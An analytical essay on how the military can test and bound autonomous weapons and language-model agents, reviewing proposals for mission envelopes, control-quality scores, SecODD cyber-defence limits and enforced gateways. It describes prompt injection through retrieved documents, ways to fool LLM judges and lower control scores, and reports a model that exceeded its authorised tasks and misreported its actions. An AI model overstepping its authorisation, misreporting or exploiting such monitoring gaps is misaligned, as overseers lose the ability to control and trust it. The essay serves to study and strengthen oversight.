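Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". There is a serious argument for this view, which is that delay causes avoidable deaths. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired Air Force general, describes how precision already reduces harm. When he commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, he ordered pilots to use bombs without explosives against air defences that Iraq had placed beside protected sites. He expects autonomous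 weapons to be more precise still, and free of the fatigue and stress that distort human decisions. Work adds that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes. Delaying a classifier that makes fewer such mistakes would therefore leave civilians at greater risk.

But this argument assumes that the classifier is better in the conditions where soldiers will use it, which testers are trying to find out. Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they can select targets, but a munition that can select targets could still select a civilian truck.

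Supporters of speed can also argue that use reveals limits no test would find, as when the Red Sea campaign exposed faults in the Navy's IFF. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had noticed those faults before the shootdown, but use alone did not get them fixed.

Military Times reports that Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons took the opposite side in a letter of 21 September, expressing concern that faster adoption was taking priority over effective governance. Their concern and Hegseth's can be included in the same calculation.

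A hypothetical base suffers one drone attack every 20 days, each killing two people on average. A new automatic gun would stop 60% of the attacks, so each day of delay in deploying it leads to an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.06 avoidable deaths, and a 60-day test would lead to 3.6. Each day, 40 friendly aircraft with two crew each also pass the base. If the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft with probability q per flight and kills both crew, it kills an average of 80q people a day. The gun saves more people than it kills only if q is below 0.06 / 80, or about 1 in 1,330. Testers would need about 4,000 flights without an error to show that with 95% confidence.

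Restricting the gun to targets below 300 feet, where the drones attack and only two friendly aircraft fly each day, raises the threshold to 0.06 / 4, or about 1 in 67. At that threshold, 200 clean flights are enough, and testers could stage them in two weeks. The restriction also cuts expected friendly losses by 95% at any given error rate.

The calculation leaves out the loss of trust after a mistake like the one that led the Air Force to restrict Patriot in 2003. Still, it suggests that the Pentagon can often get much of the speed it wants by approving a weapon quickly for a few conditions and widening them as evidence arrives. Hegseth's interim approvals allow this, but they would be safer if each one had to state the tested conditions and an expiry date, and name the person who can withdraw it.

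### Who will write, teach and enforce the limits?

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that human judgement over military AI requires a thorough understanding of a system's "operating boundaries" through development, testing and training. Responsibility for providing that understanding is only partly settled:

| Task | Known so far | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Writing limits | Each service writes procedures for its own weapons, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues joint doctrine | Whether the new command will write limits for weapons that several services share |
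| Testing them | The joint task force will run operational tests | How far those tests will be independent of the people deploying the weapon |
| Teaching them | The services train and certify operators, and the task force will also train | Who will set the length of courses and the pass mark |
| Enforcing them | Commanders in each region control the weapons they use | Whether the new command can withdraw a weapon from another commander |

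Representative Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". With the loitering munition, for example, Army testers might measure the 3 km limit, the joint task force might train the crew, and a regional commander might run the operation. If a scout then reports visibility of 4 km while enemy radars are guiding missiles at friendly aircraft, the crew needs to know whose permission counts, and nobody has yet published an answer.

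## Language-model agents in military command

A commander can limit a loitering munition by place, time and target, but needs other kinds of limits for a software agent in a headquarters, because it works on information and produces plans. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such testing can justify.

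A language-model agent combines a language model with a memory, tools such as databases and sensor feeds, and a control loop that returns each result to the model so it can choose the next step. In one of the paper's scenarios, a commander gives an agent a campaign objective. The agent gathers reports and assigns subagents to model supplies, strike options and intelligence collection. It combines their answers into courses of action, then revises them as the enemy moves, without being asked.

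Officers still choose among the options, so Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply. But the agent has already influenced their choice by selecting which sources to query.

### Why the conditions are hard to list

A carmaker can list road types, weather and speeds before anyone drives. A headquarters agent's operating conditions are harder to list in advance, because the agent finds many of its inputs while it works and staff may connect new tools or units after the tests. Text can also change the agent's task, whereas fog can blind a car's camera but cannot change the car's destination. A language model can treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction, so an enemy who can get a document into the system may be able to redirect the agent.

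Sorting the agent's actions by type does not help much either. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

The agent also changes without a software update. If it keeps a shared picture of ships and aircraft across several watches, each new officer inherits its earlier inferences along with the observations, with no labels to tell them apart. Its behaviour may drift from what testers saw while its version number stays the same, so no rule requires a new test.

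Errors can build up within a single task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes a 30-step task without error only 74% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole task, each step would have to be right about 99.97% of the time. In practice, each step starts from the result of the last, so errors are not independent and testers have to measure the success rate on whole tasks.

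They also can't test the subagents separately and add up the results, because a supply plan and a strike plan can each be sound but assume different timetables. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, whom Richard and colleagues cite, found that an attacker could get unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time alone. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary headquarters would get unsafe outputs, but it does show that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own.

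### Declaring a mission envelope

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, including that a tester can specify the inputs and that a system stays the same until someone changes it. They argue that agents weaken all eight. Testers could complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

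They think testers can support narrower claims. The first is a "bounded mission envelope", in which testers declare the role they trust the agent to perform, such as advising or planning, along with its context and assumptions. As with the automotive ODD, testers then derive the operating conditions and the abilities the agent needs, sample scenarios from the declared domain, and report how much of it they covered.

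The paper gives two reasons why this transfers poorly. Engineers can list most driving conditions in advance, but the conditions of command are contested and hard to list. Command also involves an adversary who tries to manipulate the system. Coverage is measured against the declared domain, so a team could test 95% of that domain and still miss the deception an enemy actually uses. The paper suggests generating adversarial scenarios automatically from the declared envelope, but leaves that to future work.

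A declared operating envelope is still worth having because it gives an officer grounds to refuse to use an agent outside it. If testers cleared an agent to plan supplies, nobody should assume that it can coordinate strikes.

To assess behaviour, Richard and colleagues recommend that testers judge every step the agent takes as well as its final answer, since an agent may take an unauthorised action before producing a sensible plan. Using another language model as the judge is unreliable. In work they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They would use such judges to sort cases for review, not to certify a system.

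They also want software to check high-consequence actions before they take effect, which is a form of run-time assurance. A checker can block any message to a unit outside the brigade, but it cannot verify that a plan respects the commander's intent, because nobody has written that intent as a rule precise enough to test.

Testers should repeat the same task many times to learn how much an agent's behavior normally varies, then watch for larger changes once it is deployed. One paper proposes keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent and feeding it a sample of the deployed agent's live inputs. If the two increasingly disagree, the deployed agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. The paper sets no threshold for how much disagreement should end the agent's approval, and calls choosing such thresholds a primary unresolved issue.

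### Human control as a score

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, does propose thresholds. He objects to treating human control as something a system either has or lacks, and would measure it throughout a mission with six scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Whether the agent understands instructions as the operator meant them | 0.7 |
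| Correction | How much a correction changes behaviour, compared with the change intended | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | How closely the agent's confidence in key assessments matches the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | How much remains of a budget for actions that are hard to undo | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state | 0.5 |
| Coherence | The share of agents in a group that respond and follow orders | 0.7 |

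The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six component scores. Above 0.8 the agent works normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 people watch it more closely. Below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 it needs explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 it enters a predefined safe state. Software outside the agent imposes these restrictions, so the agent's reasoning cannot override them.

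Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight hypothetical surveillance drones. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from that target, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander resets that drone's contested beliefs to neutral, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

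The formula does not produce that last figure from the events described. The irreversibility score was 0.71 at minute 33, and the budget does not refill on its own, so the overall score could not exceed 0.71 unless the commander had added to the budget. The framework allows such an addition, but none appears in the scenario.

The thresholds also conflict. With a budget of 5, the irreversibility score falls to 0.6 once the agent has spent 2. Any further spending takes the overall score below 0.6, which freezes the budget even if nothing has gone wrong. The alert at 0.3 requires spending 3.5, so it would hardly ever sound. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration.

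The belief score has a deeper flaw because it measures the agent's agreement with its operator rather than its accuracy. The watch on the *Gettysburg* believed that returning jets were missiles. An agent that shared this belief would have scored well, while one that correctly identified the jets would have scored lower and might have had its beliefs reset. A low score is a good reason to check the evidence again without assuming that the human is right.

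An enemy might also lower the score to make the agents stop working. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make the system harder to exploit but also harder for a commander to predict.

The correction score is the most useful of the six. Operators can give an agent small, harmless corrections during a mission and measure whether it complies, as long as the agent cannot tell the corrections from ordinary commands. This tests control directly instead of inferring it from the presence of an operator.

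### SecODD and automated cyber defence

Cyber defence is an easier place to set limits because engineers can list most of the actions. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the driving ODD to agents that protect computer networks. Their setting is a civilian security centre, although a military network needs similar protection. They define the permitted domain as a set of combinations:

ODD ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

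An agent might be allowed to isolate a test computer during supervised working hours, but not to cancel every user's credentials. Five kinds of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and six responses make 360 combinations, which a supervisor could review in a day, but nobody could review every possible campaign plan.

Kang and colleagues would authorise an automated action only if it meets four conditions:

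- **Bounded:** the action belongs to the permitted set.
- **Interruptible:** a qualified person can override it within a set time. Logs and drills supply an estimate of the probability.
- **Recoverable:** staff have rehearsed reversing it, or have a documented fallback if it has a high impact.
- **Reconstructable:** a log that the agent cannot rewrite records what it did and which versions of the model and instructions it used.

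The probability that a person will override a mistake is a better measure of human oversight than a fixed delay. ARI, a US policy group, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers and an exclusion for urgent defence. If analysts in a drill stopped 40 of 100 staged mistakes within five seconds and 85 within a minute, a five-second delay would satisfy the proposed rule but leave 60 mistakes uncorrected.

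In the first of two hypothetical incidents, an agent sees files being renamed rapidly on an important server. It diagnoses ransomware, isolates the server and freezes an account that software uses to run the service, but staff were moving the files as planned. The action fails only the test of being bounded, because nobody had told the agent about the move. People could have intervened, the action was reversible and the log was complete.

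Even that result may be generous. Elsewhere, the framework gives freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, which needs stricter controls, but in the incident the same action is classed as merely reversible. If the framework's designers can class an action too low, a busy security team can too.

In the other incident, clocks drift after maintenance and many login codes fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out every user, and a human reviews the decision only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove mass lockouts from the agent's authority and let it slow down logins instead.

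The domain can also expand in an emergency. A severe ransomware alert, together with a recent check of the system's integrity, may temporarily permit the agent to isolate production computers. This is sensible against real ransomware, but an attacker who can fake the alert may be able to make the agent shut down the service.

| | Richard and colleagues | Sahoo | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
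| Specified | A role, its context and rules for high-consequence actions | Six scores and a budget for irreversible actions | Permitted combinations of asset, time, data and response |
| Monitored | Variation between runs, and later changes in behaviour | The lowest of the six scores | Override time, recovery time and completeness of the log |
| Trigger for a fallback | A rule blocks an action, or a change in behaviour reopens approval | The score falls below 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 | Missing context returns the agent to giving advice; a failed recovery rehearsal suspends its authority; an operator can halt it |
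| Tested? | No. They reviewed documents and interviewed about a dozen experts | No. One invented drone mission | No. Two incidents worked through on paper |

SecODD is the closest to being usable in a headquarters now, at least for agents with a short list of actions. Adding Sahoo's correction test would strengthen it, because an agent can keep to its permitted actions and still ignore a correction.

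### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of an instruction

All three proposals put at least some controls outside the model. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra supports that choice. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

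Jain also said the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Commanders would want that persistence in an agent, but it may also give a model more occasions to look for a way around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

The published accounts give no failure rate, and the tests concerned a commercial product, so they are not a basis for estimating how often a military agent would exceed its orders. However, they show that a leading developer, with a launch date approaching, could not get its model to stay within its authorisation reliably enough for release. An instruction not to open a database makes a model less likely to open it, but an enforced limit, such as withholding the password, prevents it from doing so if it has no other way in.

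The model also did not always report its actions accurately. In Sahoo's framework, the agent writes the summaries that its operator confirms, so a false summary could keep the synchronisation score high while the operator's understanding got worse. SecODD's separate log is safer because it records the commands themselves.

Other agents have had similar trouble acting safely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored lower on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). Newer models may score higher, but the gap suggests that an agent that writes responsibly may not act safely.

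### An invented agent for planning fuel deliveries

Bensalem and colleagues would give each agent an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: its level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. A brigade headquarters could apply this to an agent that plans fuel deliveries. The agent's level of autonomy allows it only to give advice. Software outside the model enforces the limits below. This software includes a gateway, a simple program between the model and its tools.

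| Limit | Enforcement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Three sources: unit fuel reports, the engineers' road map and the weather forecast | The agent's account cannot open anything else | The request fails and the duty officer receives a notice |
| Three actions: read a source, write a draft, send the draft to the duty officer | The gateway offers no other tools | The gateway refuses the request and logs it |
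| 30 minutes per task | The account's access expires | The officer receives the draft, marked as unfinished |
| Fuel reports no more than 30 minutes old at the start | The gateway checks the time on each report | The task does not start, and a planner does it by hand |
| No memory between tasks | Each task starts from the same stored copy of the agent | If the copy has changed, the task does not start |

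The age limit on reports depends on how fast vehicles burn fuel. If a company uses up to 1,500 litres an hour and planners can tolerate an error of 1,500 litres, a report can be up to an hour old when the draft is finished. The task can take 30 minutes, so the report can be no more than 30 minutes old when the task starts.

The envelope also needs a performance bound, for example that at most one draft in 100 leaves a unit without enough fuel for its next move. As with the survey boat, 299 trials without such a failure would support this bound with 95% confidence. Each trial should use a different situation, drawn from the work the agent is expected to do, and testers would have to repeat the trials whenever the supplier changed the model.

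None of these limits guarantees a good plan. If an enemy adds a false road closure to the engineers' map, the agent may send a convoy down the wrong road without breaking any of them. The duty officer needs time to catch such errors. If a proper check takes ten minutes, six drafts an hour would fill the officer's whole shift, so the gateway might accept only three. Staff should also occasionally slip in a flawed draft. Richard and colleagues consider it essential to record when operators reject a recommendation and why, since an officer who approves everything has in effect handed the decision to the agent.

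The restrictions make the agent less useful. Without memory, it cannot learn that one company always under-reports its fuel. It also cannot ask a neighbouring brigade for spare fuel. Planners will soon ask for both abilities, and each request should lead to new tests, even if it looks like a minor convenience.

### Limits set by suppliers

OpenAI enforced its own limit by not releasing the model. Once a customer has a model, the supplier has less control. The supplier can train the model to refuse some requests or restrict its uses by contract, but it may be unable to see how the model is used on a classified network.

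ARI's April 2026 policy paper cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude through the Pentagon's Maven system in the war with Iran. It also describes a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to preserve full capabilities and Anthropic wanted to keep safety guardrails.

Both sides of any such contract need to distinguish limits on purpose from limits on performance. A government and a supplier can reasonably disagree about who should set a limit on purpose, such as "not for selecting targets". The government answers for military decisions and will not want a company to be able to interrupt an operation, while the supplier may not want to provide a tool for uses it considers wrong or unsafe. A government may have the authority to ignore a limit on performance, such as "tested only on reports in English", but ignoring it will not improve the model's ability to read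 Persian.

ARI wants Congress to require suppliers to document known failure modes and suitable uses before they win a contract. This would help commanders write orders, but a document about the model alone would not be enough. The fuel agent's supplier could report how often the model misreads a table, but only the brigade could find out how often its units' reports are wrong.
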